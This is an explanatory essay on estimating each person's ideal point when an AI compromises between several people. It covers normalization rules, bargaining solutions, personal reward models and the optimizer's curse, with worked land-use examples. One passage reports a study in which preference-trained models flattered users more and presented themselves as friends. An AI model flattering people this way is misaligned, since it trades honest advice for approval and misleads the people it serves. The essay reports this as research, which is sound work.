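# Estimating a person's best attainable outcome by optimizing a model of their preferences over an AI's policies

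## What an ideal point is and which rules use it

In the theory of bargaining and social choice, a person's ideal point is the highest utility that any available option could give that person. Several rules for compromise use it to compare how well each person does with how well that person could have done. Economists have used the idea since at least the 1970s, mostly for two parties dividing something between them. An AI system that acts for more than one person also needs a rule for compromising between them. Its developers can find each person's ideal point in a new way, by training a model of that person's preferences and then searching for the AI behaviour that scores highest under the model.

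Suppose Ana and Ben own a piece of land together and leave an AI to manage it. Ana wants a wood there and Ben wants a farm. The AI has to choose one policy for both of them, where a policy is a rule for how the AI acts in every situation. For simplicity, assume there are only three policies. The table gives each policy's expected utility for each person, which is the average value the person places on the possible results, weighted by their probability under that policy.

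| Policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed planting | 9 | 20 |
| Farm | 0 | 50 |

If Ana and Ben fail to agree, the land lies idle, and both of them rate that at 0 as well.

### Why the AI cannot simply add the columns

Adding the two columns gives 10 for the wood, 29 for mixed planting and 50 for the farm, so the farm wins. The problem with adding them is that a standard utility function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, records only one person's choices among gambles. Ana's 9 for mixed planting means that she would be equally happy with a 90% chance of the wood and a 10% chance of the farm. This fixes only where mixed planting lies between her best and worst policies. Nash (1950) observed in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for someone, then so is au + b for any positive a.

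So Ana's column could just as well be 100, 90 and 0, and mixed planting would then have the highest sum, 110. It could also be 1,000, 900 and 0, and the wood would then have the highest sum, 1,000 against 920 for mixed planting. Her preferences are the same in all three cases. The shift b doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, since it adds the same amount to every policy's total, but it does affect rules that use ratios or products.

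The same problem arises when one person compares moral theories. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong considers someone who is unsure which theory is right and wants to weight each by how credible it seems. Total utilitarianism counts the summed welfare of everyone who exists, so it assigns far larger numbers to big populations than average utilitarianism does. It therefore wins by default, even when the person thinks it very unlikely. An even less likely theory that multiplies welfare exponentially with population would beat both. The outcome depends on the size of each theory's numbers, which is arbitrary.

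*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) describes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose everyone's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, so the AI still has to choose them for Ana and Ben.

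The usual solution is to normalize by putting every person's utilities on a common scale with a fixed procedure. Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that most formulas for collective welfare make sense only after such a step. Many procedures exist, and not all of them involve a person's best option. In work on dividing up goods, researchers commonly assume that each person's utilities for all the items sum to one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) models a person's utility as a weighted sum of features of the outcome, and one of its two normalizations makes the weights sum to one. That normalization depends only on the person's priorities, whereas normalizing by the ideal point makes the scale also depend on which policies are available.

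### The definition

Write Π for the feasible policy set, the policies that the AI could carry out. Person i's ideal point is

I_i(Π) = max over π in Π of E[u_i | π],

where E[u_i | π] is person i's expected utility if the AI follows policy π. Ana's ideal point is 10, from the wood, and Ben's is 50, from the farm.

A person's ideal point is the highest expected utility that any of the AI's policies gives them, so it can be lower than the utility of their best possible outcome. Suppose the AI has a fourth policy, which is to plant an untested crop. With probability 10% the crop thrives and Ben gets a utility of 200; otherwise it fails and he gets 0. Ben's best possible outcome is now worth 200 to him, but his ideal point is still 50 because planting the untested crop has an expected utility of only 20.

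Armstrong also compares policies, specifically the deterministic ones an agent can follow. He considers these a natural choice because they are what the agent really controls. When a commenter objected that scaling by best and worst cases would let far-fetched possibilities determine behaviour, he replied that these cases are expected utilities given a policy, not the most extreme outcomes possible. This partly answers the objection. It excludes lucky accidents, but it leaves in any policy that the AI could carry out but never would, and people disagree about which of those belong in Π.

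Leaving out randomized policies does not change the ideal point. If the AI tosses a weighted coin to choose between the farm and mixed planting, Ben's expected utility is a weighted average of 50 and 20, which cannot exceed 50. Randomization does matter for compromises, as shown below.

### Relative utilitarianism

The simplest use of the ideal point is to stretch or shrink each person's utilities until the worst policy sits at 0 and the best at 1. Armstrong calls this the min-max normalization. Adding up the results gives relative utilitarianism, for which Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, supplied a set of axioms. Let m_i(Π) be the lowest expected utility that any policy in Π gives person i. The AI then chooses the policy π that maximizes

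the sum over i of (E[u_i | π] − m_i(Π)) / (I_i(Π) − m_i(Π)).

The ideal point appears in the denominator, so it sets the weight of each person's utility. The higher a person's ideal point, the less each unit of their utility counts. One of Ana's units counts as 1/10 and one of Ben's as 1/50. The wood and the farm each score 1, and mixed planting wins with 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Multiplying Ana's column by 100 no longer changes the scores, since her ideal point grows by the same factor. A person who is indifferent between all the policies would have a denominator of zero, so Armstrong leaves such utilities out, which is reasonable because no choice of policy can affect them.

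In Börgers and Choo's formulation, the rule assumes that moving one percentage point of probability from Ana's least preferred option to her most preferred one counts exactly as much as doing the same for Ben. One can defend this as equal treatment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an early proposal for an AI that would serve many people's values, concedes that simply adding people's numbers has no rigorous basis, and it gives everyone the same maximum and minimum as a fair way to resolve disagreements.

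One objection is that the rule gives Ana's and Ben's scales the same length even if Ana cares only mildly about trees and Ben's livelihood depends on the farm. But choices among gambles cannot reveal this difference, so a planner who wants to act on it needs another kind of information. I_i(Π) and m_i(Π) at least come from the same preferences that the AI has to learn anyway. Armstrong has a separate worry about the lower end of the scale. He doesn't see why the worst possible policy should affect a person's weight at all, and he suspects that this allows extortion.

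For that reason, he finds the mean-max normalization most appealing. It sets the distance between the average policy and the best policy to 1. The average represents a policy picked at random, so the distance measures how much an agent with a single goal could gain by choosing well. The ideal point is still the upper end of the scale, but the lower end is now the average policy.

However, adding copies of a policy can change which policy wins under the mean-max. With the three original policies equally likely, Ana's average is 6.3 and Ben's is 23.3, so the distances to their ideal points are 3.7 and 26.7, and mixed planting has the highest weighted sum. Now add three copies of the wood policy that differ only in the colour of the fence, which neither owner cares about. Ana's average rises to 8.2 and Ben's falls to 11.7. The distances become 1.8 and 38.3, which raises Ana's weight so much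 that the wood narrowly wins. Such copies don't affect the min-max normalization, because they can't change anyone's best or worst value. Armstrong compares five normalizations, including two based on the spread of utilities across policies, and finds that the min-max has the best formal properties, although he calls it the dumbest. None of the five removes every incentive for people to misreport their preferences.

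### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

A rule that maximizes a sum can leave one person far behind, and mixed planting does give Ana 90% of her range and Ben only 40%. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two people that equalizes these fractions instead. It starts from a disagreement point, the utilities d_i that people get if they reach no agreement. In the form that Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give for any number of people, one finds the largest number β for which some feasible policy π satisfies

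E[u_i | π] = d_i + β (I_i(Π) − d_i) for every person i.

Each person's utility rises by the same fraction β of the distance from the disagreement point to their own ideal point, and β is as large as the policies allow. On a graph with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, the solution is where the line from the disagreement point to the point where both reach their ideal points crosses the edge of the feasible region.

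For Ana and Ben, the AI follows the mixed-planting policy with probability 2/3 and the farm policy with probability 1/3. This gives Ana 6 and Ben 30, which is 60% of the maximum for each. If randomizing is impossible, there may be no policy on the line. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses an extension of the rule. It considers only the efficient options, meaning those that no other option improves on for one party without loss to another. From these it picks the option that makes the smallest fraction of their maximum that any party gets as large as possible. Among the three pure policies, it picks mixed planting, where the smallest fraction is 40%.

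With three or more people, the equal-fraction rule can be wasteful even when randomizing is allowed. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes a case where every efficient lottery gives the third person a utility of 1, but the equal-fraction rule gives all three people 1/2, which lowers the third person's utility without benefiting anyone else.

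Definitions of the ideal point also differ in which options they count. Chen and Hooker take the maximum over everything feasible, as the definition above does. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* counts only options that leave everyone at least as well off as no agreement. The two versions agree in the example so far, but they would differ if the AI could also fence Ben out, giving Ana 12 and Ben −5. Ana's ideal point would then be 12 on the first version and 11.4 on the second. The 11.4 comes from a lottery that fences Ben out with 80% probability and otherwise plants both, which leaves Ben at exactly 0. The second version seems better suited to voluntary bargaining, where Ben would never agree to be fenced out. It is less clear that it suits an AI that can fence him out without his agreement.

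### The Nash solution, which has no ideal point in it

Nash's own rule is older. It chooses the policy π, again with randomizing allowed, that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over disagreement:

(E[u_Ana | π] − d_Ana) × (E[u_Ben | π] − d_Ben).

Multiplying Ana's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same policy still has the highest product. The rule therefore doesn't need to normalize utilities by a best case, and it requires a disagreement point but no ideal point. In the land example, the AI would follow the mixed-planting policy with probability 5/6 and the farm policy with probability 1/6. Ana gets 7.5 and Ben 25, for a product of 187.5, compared with 180 for both the relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices.

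The practical difference appears when a policy that the AI would never have chosen is removed. Without the wood, Nash's solution stays at 7.5 for Ana and 25 for Ben, because it is still available and still has the largest product. But Ana's ideal point drops from 10 to 9, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 5.6 for Ana and 31.3 for Ben, which leaves Ana worse off than before.

Kalai and Smorodinsky justify accepting this with a principle called individual monotonicity. As Rachmilevitch explains it, if the feasible set grows so that Ben could have at least as much as before at every level of Ana's utility, and Ana's ideal point doesn't change, then Ben should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the efficient options are the points (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), with Ana's utility first, together with the coin tosses between neighbouring points. Nash's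 solution is (0.75, 0.75). If the option (1, 0.7) is added, Ben could have at least as much as before at every level of Ana's utility, but Nash's solution moves to the new option and Ben's utility falls to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people 0.75 before the change and about 0.77 after it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which compares bargaining rules for a special kind of cooperation, explains the intuition that this is fairer because someone with better options should gain more from the bargain. The paper still judges the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution less suitable for its own purpose.

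Both rules depend on the disagreement point, where the bargaining starts, and Chen and Hooker note that an unfair disagreement point can lead to an unfair result. They also object that the axioms behind both rules assume people's utilities can't be compared, which arguably excludes the comparisons needed to judge fairness.

Other rules measure how far each person falls short of their ideal point. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) lists the equal-loss solution, which makes both shortfalls the same, and a wider family of rules that minimize the distance to the pair of ideal points. With the raw numbers for the land, equal loss would leave Ana with 2.3 and Ben with 42.3, each 7.7 short, so the rule is useful only if both people's numbers are on a common scale. Nalebuff (2019) shows that Nash's axioms lead to a different outcome when one counts losses from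 the ideal point instead of gains over disagreement, and he warns that each side will choose the framing that favours it.

### The joint ideal point is usually out of reach

Together, the two ideal points make the pair (10, 50). No policy can achieve both values, because Ana's 10 requires the wood, Ben's 50 requires the farm, and the AI can follow only one policy on the land. Binois and colleagues call the corresponding point in their setting the utopia point and describe it as generically unfeasible. Such a point is attainable only when a single policy is best for everybody, in which case no compromise is needed.

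The AI cannot observe the joint ideal point by carrying out a policy and recording how satisfied everyone is, because each coordinate belongs to a different course of action and at most one of those will ever happen. The other coordinates remain estimates of what would have happened.

### "Ideal point" as a location

The term "ideal point" has another, equally established meaning, which can cause confusion. In spatial models of voting, a voter's ideal point is the position the voter likes best, such as a place on a line from left to right. The psychologist Clyde Coombs used the same idea for preferences in general, and *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI in a framework for learning the preferences of people who disagree. PAL represents each possible output of a system as a point in a many-dimensional space. Each user has an unknown ideal point in that space and prefers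 whichever of two outputs is nearer to it. PAL estimates a user's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototype points shared by the whole population.

An ideal point in this sense is a list of coordinates that describes what someone wants. In bargaining theory, a person's ideal point is a single number on their utility scale, and it depends on both what the person wants and what the AI can do. Ben's preferred location might be a farm with twice the acreage, which no policy can provide. His bargaining ideal point would still be 50, the value of the best farm that the land permits. From here on, "ideal point" has only the bargaining sense.

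### Reward models

All of this takes the utilities as given, but in practice someone has to learn them. Developers usually do this by training a reward model, generally a neural network, on a person's or a group's judgements so that it predicts how much they value an outcome. The judgements are mostly pairwise comparisons, in which people see two outputs and say which they prefer. Chen and colleagues describe the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the outputs' scores. Training adjusts the scores to fit the answers. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference for A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies. The size of a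 point depends on how consistently people answer, which may not match how much they care. Chen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of fitting one reward model to everybody, as though everyone had the same preferences. A compromise between Ana and Ben needs a separate model for each of them, or at least one that can tell them apart, and then a search for each person through the AI's policies to find the one their model scores highest.

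## How the estimate is computed

A developer estimates Ana's ideal point as the highest score the search finds under her reward model. This estimate can be too high if the model overrates the policy found, or too low if the search misses a better one.

### Fitting a model to one person's answers

Ana may compare single outputs, such as two replies to the same question, or the long-run results of two policies, which are closer to what an ideal point measures. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 26 people compared the results of different ways of allocating donor hearts. Each description gave six figures, such as the average years of life gained per heart and the average distance that a heart travels. The algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person, with a range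 from 17 to 74. The researchers didn't require the descriptions to match the results of any feasible policy, so that they could apply the same fitted utilities if other policies became possible later.

The developer then fits scores to the answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. In shorter notation, its probability that Ana prefers A to B is σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, state the quantity that training minimizes:

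−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The sum is over Ana's comparisons. In each one, x is the situation, y⁺ is the result she preferred, and y⁻ is the one she rejected. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gave her choice a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if the probability was 10%, so the model's confident mistakes have the most effect on training.

A large neural network can fit a few dozen answers perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Cai and colleagues argue that a separate model for each person therefore overfits, while one model for everyone misses what is particular to each person. Like several other groups, they use a compromise:

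r_i(x, y) = Σ_k w_ik φ_k(x, y).

The developer learns one shared set of functions φ_k from everybody's data. Only the weights w_ik are specific to person i, so fitting the model to Ana means estimating a few numbers. But the model can't represent a taste that no combination of the shared functions expresses.

The heart study restricts utilities further, to weighted sums of the six figures. It also gives a proof that some restriction is necessary. If two people's utilities can be any increasing functions of the figures, the amount of information needed from them to find the option with the highest total utility grows exponentially with the number of figures.

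### Searching for the highest score

The search begins from an existing policy π₀, usually an AI that already works reasonably well. For a language model, a policy gives a probability for every possible response to every situation. Developers often limit how far the search may go from π₀, since the reward model has usually learned from outputs similar to those of π₀ and is less reliable elsewhere. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

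KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where the average is over situations x and over responses y that the new policy π gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π comes to favour responses that π₀ would rarely give. A KL budget is a cap on this number.

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n candidate responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest score. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it with n = 16. This procedure is itself a policy, and its score is the average score of the responses it keeps over many situations. If no two candidates tie, its divergence from π₀ is log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model. That comes to 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. A divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 candidates for every situation, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute long before it gets far from π₀.

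Reinforcement learning changes the AI itself instead of filtering its outputs. The developer repeatedly adjusts the AI's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and typically maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

A smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀, so choosing β amounts to choosing a KL budget. Ma and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm of this kind. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the AI directly on the comparisons, with β in the same role. This saves a step if one only wants the policy, but it produces no separate score to record, so estimating an ideal point would still require a reward model.

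The estimate is the final policy's average reward score without the KL penalty, because the penalty isn't part of Ana's preferences. It covers only policies within the budget, so if the best policy for her lies outside the budget, the search can't find it.

In the heart study, the researchers could check their search against an upper limit. They averaged the 26 people's weights and trained a policy for the average on US data from the first three months of 2019. In a simulation of the rest of that year, the policy reached 0.441 on the fitted utility, compared with 0.308 for the current US rules. An allocation with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors reached 0.466, so the search came within about 5% of a score that no realistic policy could beat. Finding each participant's ideal point would require running the optimization 26 times, once with each person's own weights. For a language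 model, the developer usually has no such upper limit to compare with, so they can't tell how much a longer search would add.

### Repeating the search for everyone

Most of the computation in best-of-n goes into generating the candidates, which everyone can share. With 1,000 people and 16 candidates per situation, the AI writes 16 responses and the developer computes 16,000 scores. If the reward models share their functions φ_k, the developer evaluates these once per candidate, and each person's score is a short weighted sum. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because each person needs a separate training run. Kirk and colleagues avoid this by training one language model for all their users and giving it ten extra input vectors for each user. None of these methods reduces the number of questions people have to answer, which at 40 each comes to 40,000 comparisons for 1,000 people.

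A single score for how well a plan serves the whole group doesn't give any individual's ideal point, and it is less stable than separate scores for each person, though asking a language model for one might save effort. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote group travel plans without changing their content. When one of the language models they tested gave each plan an overall score, the rewriting caused 3.5 times as much variance in the scores for groups of eight as for groups of two. When the model scored each traveller's satisfaction separately and the researchers averaged the scores with equal weights, the ratio was only 1.2.

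Engineers follow the same procedure when they optimize a design for several objectives, such as low weight and high strength. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, define the ideal point by optimizing each objective alone. The results can go into a pay-off table, where each row shows how one of these optima performs on all the objectives. For the land, it would look like this:

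| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for Ana (wood) | 10 | 0 |
| Best policy for Ben (farm) | 0 | 50 |

The diagonal gives the ideal points, 10 and 50. The worst entry in each column gives a possible lower anchor with almost no extra computation, since the searches have already found the policies. With two people, this anchor is the worst value the person gets from any efficient policy. Binois and colleagues warn that with three or more people, the anchor can be higher or lower than that value.

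The engineer can test whether the winning design performs as predicted, because a simulation or a measurement can evaluate the objective. But an AI developer who has found a policy for Ana has only a model's prediction of how much she would value it.

### What the scores have to measure

Even a perfect fit to Ana's answers doesn't put the scores on her utility scale. Suppose she prefers A to B with probability σ((u_A − u_B)/s), where u is her utility and s is larger the less consistently she answers. The Bradley-Terry model then fits her answers perfectly with

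r = u/s + c

for any constant c. If Ben had exactly the same utilities but twice her s, his scores would be half as far apart. The distance from his lower anchor to his ideal point would also be half as long, only because his answers were less consistent.

Normalization removes the offset c and the scale s from the model's scores. If r is the policy's score, m the score of the lower anchor and I the score of the best policy, then (r − m)/(I − m) equals the corresponding fraction in true utilities, because subtraction cancels c and division cancels s. This requires the same model to produce all three scores.

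If Ana only compares responses to the same question, her answers leave a separate constant undetermined for each question. These constants don't affect how policies compare as long as all policies face the same questions, because they add the same amount to every policy's average. But a policy for managing land influences which situations come up later, so the constants no longer cancel. Ana would then have to compare whole courses of events.

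Normalization also can't correct scores that aren't a linear function of utility. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that equal differences in utility always produce equally consistent choices. Suppose Ana and Ben instead distinguish good results more sharply than bad ones, and the fitted scores are the squares of their utilities. Ana's scores for the wood, mixed planting and the farm are then 100, 81 and 0, so normalization gives mixed planting 0.81 instead of its true value of 0.9. Ben's farm scores 2,500, but the untested crop, with its 10% chance of a utility of 200, averages 4,000, so the search would choose the crop, which is worth 20 to him, over the farm, which is worth 50.

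The shape affects the compromise even when the search finds the right policies. With the three original policies, correct scores for Ben and squared scores for Ana, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would follow the mixed-planting policy with probability 71% instead of the correct 67%. Ana would get 64% of her true maximum and Ben 57% of his, whereas the correct solution gives both of them 60%. Binois and colleagues similarly note that changing an engineering objective's units or zero point doesn't change the solution, but taking its logarithm can.

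More basically, people's choices may not show what they value. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. The models the researchers trained on people's preferences also flattered users more and presented themselves more as friends, and participants favored both. If people would on reflection prefer honest advice, then even a model that predicts their choices perfectly doesn't measure what they value.

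### Two errors that partly cancel

Suppose that the developer has solved these problems of scale and that the model's scores are in the same units as Ana's utility. Three numbers then matter: the model's score for the policy that the search found, the true utility of that policy, and the true ideal point. Write π̂ for the policy found, r(π̂) for its score, u(π̂) for its true utility and I for the true ideal point. The error in the estimate is r(π̂) − I. Adding and subtracting u(π̂) gives

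r(π̂) − I = [r(π̂) − u(π̂)] − [I − u(π̂)],

or, in words,

inflation = overvaluation − search shortfall.

Overvaluation can be positive or negative, but the search shortfall can't be negative because no feasible policy is worth more to Ana than her best one.

Here is an invented example with five feasible policies.

| Policy | True utility | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 50 |
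| C | 70 | 66 |
| D | 62 | 78 |
| E | 20 | 90 |

The true ideal point is 70, which policy C achieves. It stays at 70 no matter how many policies the search examines, because all five remain feasible.

| Policies searched | Policy found | Score recorded | True utility | Overvaluation | Search shortfall | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | C | 66 | 70 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| A to D | D | 78 | 62 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
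| A to E | E | 90 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The shortest search finds the best policy and slightly underestimates its value. Adding D raises the recorded score by 12, but the policy found has a true utility 8 lower. After the full search, the estimate is 20 too high and the policy it found is nearly worthless. The developer sees only the scores of 66, 78 and 90, so the search appears to be making steady progress.

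In the last row, the search has examined every policy, so the shortfall of 50 comes entirely from errors in the model. A longer search reduces a shortfall caused by stopping too early, but not one caused by a bad model.

The inflation is also a poor guide to how good the policy is. If E had scored 79 instead of 90, the inflation would have been 9, hardly more than with D, but the policy found would still have been worth only 20. If the AI uses the search only to estimate Ana's ideal point, it never has to carry out E, so only the original 20 points of inflation matter. If it follows the policy it found, Ana loses 50 points.

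### How well reward models predict individual people

Researchers usually test a personal reward model on comparisons kept out of training and report the share it predicts correctly. Guessing would get 50%. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because accuracy describes typical pairs, while the estimate depends on the score of one extreme policy. In the five-policy example, the model orders five of the six pairs among A, B, C and D correctly (83%) but still overestimates the ideal point by 8. Low accuracy is still a bad sign, and accuracy is often low for individual people.

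One reason is that people answer few questions. In the data that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses, the median person supplied 7 usable pairs on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous language models, and 22 in PRISM, a dataset of replies rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *Drift* (2025) notes that nobody in PRISM contributed more than 50 judgements, too few to build a personal reward model that could serve as a standard for testing others. When *EXACT* (2026) fitted a separate reward model to each of 10 PRISM users, with about 20 pairs per user, accuracy averaged 50%, 55% or 59%, depending on the underlying language model.

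Collecting more answers from each person may not be enough to capture their individual preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Its model adds a personal part to a part that everyone shares. The model predicted about 67% of new comparisons correctly, against 64% for the general reward model it was built on. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the personal part didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For newcomers with only 5 comparisons, fitting a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

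The method may have been too weak to detect real individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues checked this with artificial users whose tastes they had chosen. A model of each user's own taste predicted 91% of these users' comparisons, while a single model for everyone predicted 52%. So the method can find strong individual differences, though it could still miss subtle ones. The question isn't settled, because Cai and colleagues report consistent gains from their own version of personal weights. Older successes seem to warrant some caution, however, since the developers of LoRe, an earlier method, told Eldagla and colleagues that a data-processing bug had affected its published accuracies.

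Kirk and colleagues tested the policies instead of the predictions. They had 530 PRISM participants return two years later and talk to four language models without knowing which was which. Participants chose the first reply of the model tuned to them individually in 31.8% of trials. They chose the model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences in 28.5% and the untuned one in 22.0%, so most of the improvement over the untuned model came from other people's data. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated whole conversations with the individually tuned model only about 1.5 points higher than those with the pooled one.

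Even a perfect model of someone's preferences would fail to predict some of their answers, because people are not fully consistent. Participants both rated and ranked their four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials.

Ma and colleagues report higher figures. The best general-purpose model they tested reached 75.9%, and reward models trained for personalization ranged from about 49% to 68%. But a language model wrote each pair so that one reply met the user's known wishes and the other avoided them, which probably made the differences clearer than in ordinary use. Most of the tests also withheld the user's history, which may have lowered the scores, so they partly measure how far individual wishes overlap with general ones. The researchers also ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the replies that a search with each model found.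 They describe the relationship as strong, but the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, which is compatible with no relationship given only six models.

The heart study offers the most encouraging evidence for a model of a single person. Each person answered ten random check questions, and the fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers correctly. That rises to 91.2% if errors of up to 0.1 in utility count as correct, so many of the mistakes were small. But the task was unusually favourable, because six numbers described every result and the algorithm selected each question for the person answering. No such short description exists for everything a language model might write.

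If the personal part of a reward model contributes almost nothing, the models for Ana and Ben will rank policies nearly the same way. Searches using these models will then find nearly the same policy, and the joint ideal point will look attainable when it isn't.

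## Why picking the highest prediction overstates utility

Even if Ana's reward model gave every policy a score that was correct on average, the highest score would still tend to be too high, because searching for it favours policies that the model happens to overrate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate.

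### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The analysts' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the manager who picks it expects 0.85 and gets 0. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors.

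The general result has a short proof. Let u_i be the true utility of policy i and r_i its score, and assume that E[r_i] = u_i for every policy. Call the truly best policy b. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest score is at least as high as b's own score:

max_i r_i ≥ r_b.

Taking averages on both sides gives

E[max_i r_i] ≥ E[r_b] = u_b = max_i u_i.

The two ends are equal only if no other policy ever scores higher than b. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, independent or equally large. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same result for experiments that compare treatments, such as versions of a web page. It uses Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of convex functions.

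If the scores are unbiased, the inflation defined in the previous section is never negative on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the same for the overvaluation, which equals the inflation plus the search shortfall.

The two errors are easy to confuse. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and first reported an average disappointment of 0.22. After a consultant noticed a problem with their figures, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54. The highest estimate averages about 1.22, which exceeds the best option's true value by 0.22. This excess is the inflation. But the manager picks the best option only 73% of the time, and the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, so the disappointment is 0.54. The figure first reported as disappointment is close to the inflation, which is the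 error that matters for an ideal point.

Picking the highest estimate overstates value less when the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so it is correct on average. A reward model probably makes similar errors about similar policies. If so, picking the best of a thousand slightly different ways of planting the wood would overstate the value of the chosen policy less than picking the best of a thousand policies with independent errors.

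Averaging over many situations doesn't remove the bias. In each situation, the response that best-of-n keeps has a score that is too high on average, so the policy's average score is also too high. Adding more situations only makes this inflated average more precise. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes a similar case in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, in which someone picks one of two options in each of many circumstances and then averages the estimated payoffs. He points out that the mistake is in taking the estimates at face value, not in the choices themselves. That distinction doesn't help much with ideal points, because the compromise uses the estimates themselves.

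### When true utilities vary too

A search can't gain anything when all three options are equally good. In a more realistic model, some policies are better than others. Suppose the true utilities of the AI's n policies for Ana are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the value of an average policy, and standard deviation σ. The reward model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ to each utility, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²).

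Write a_n for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The 0.85 above is a_3, and a_1000 is about 3.24. On average,

- the highest score is √(σ² + τ²) · a_n,
- the policy with that score has a true utility of σ²/√(σ² + τ²) · a_n, and
- the truly best policy has a utility of σ · a_n.

The formulas for the highest score and the best policy follow directly from the definition of a_n. The formula for the policy found depends on how much of a high score is real. If a policy has score r, its expected true utility is

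E[u | r] = r · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general version of this formula. They interpret it to mean that optimization is split between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. Multiplying the average highest score by the true reward's share gives the average true utility of the policy found.

With 1,000 policies and σ = τ = 1, the highest score averages 4.58, but the policy with that score has an average utility of only 2.29. The overvaluation is therefore 2.29, half of the score. The best policy has an average utility of 3.24, so the search shortfall is 0.95. Subtracting the shortfall from the overvaluation leaves an inflation of 1.34, the amount by which the highest score overstates the best policy's utility.

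The table shows how these numbers depend on the size of the errors, still with 1,000 policies and σ = 1.

| τ | Pairs ordered correctly | Highest score | True utility of policy found | True ideal point | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 75% | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 65% | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 | 4.01 |

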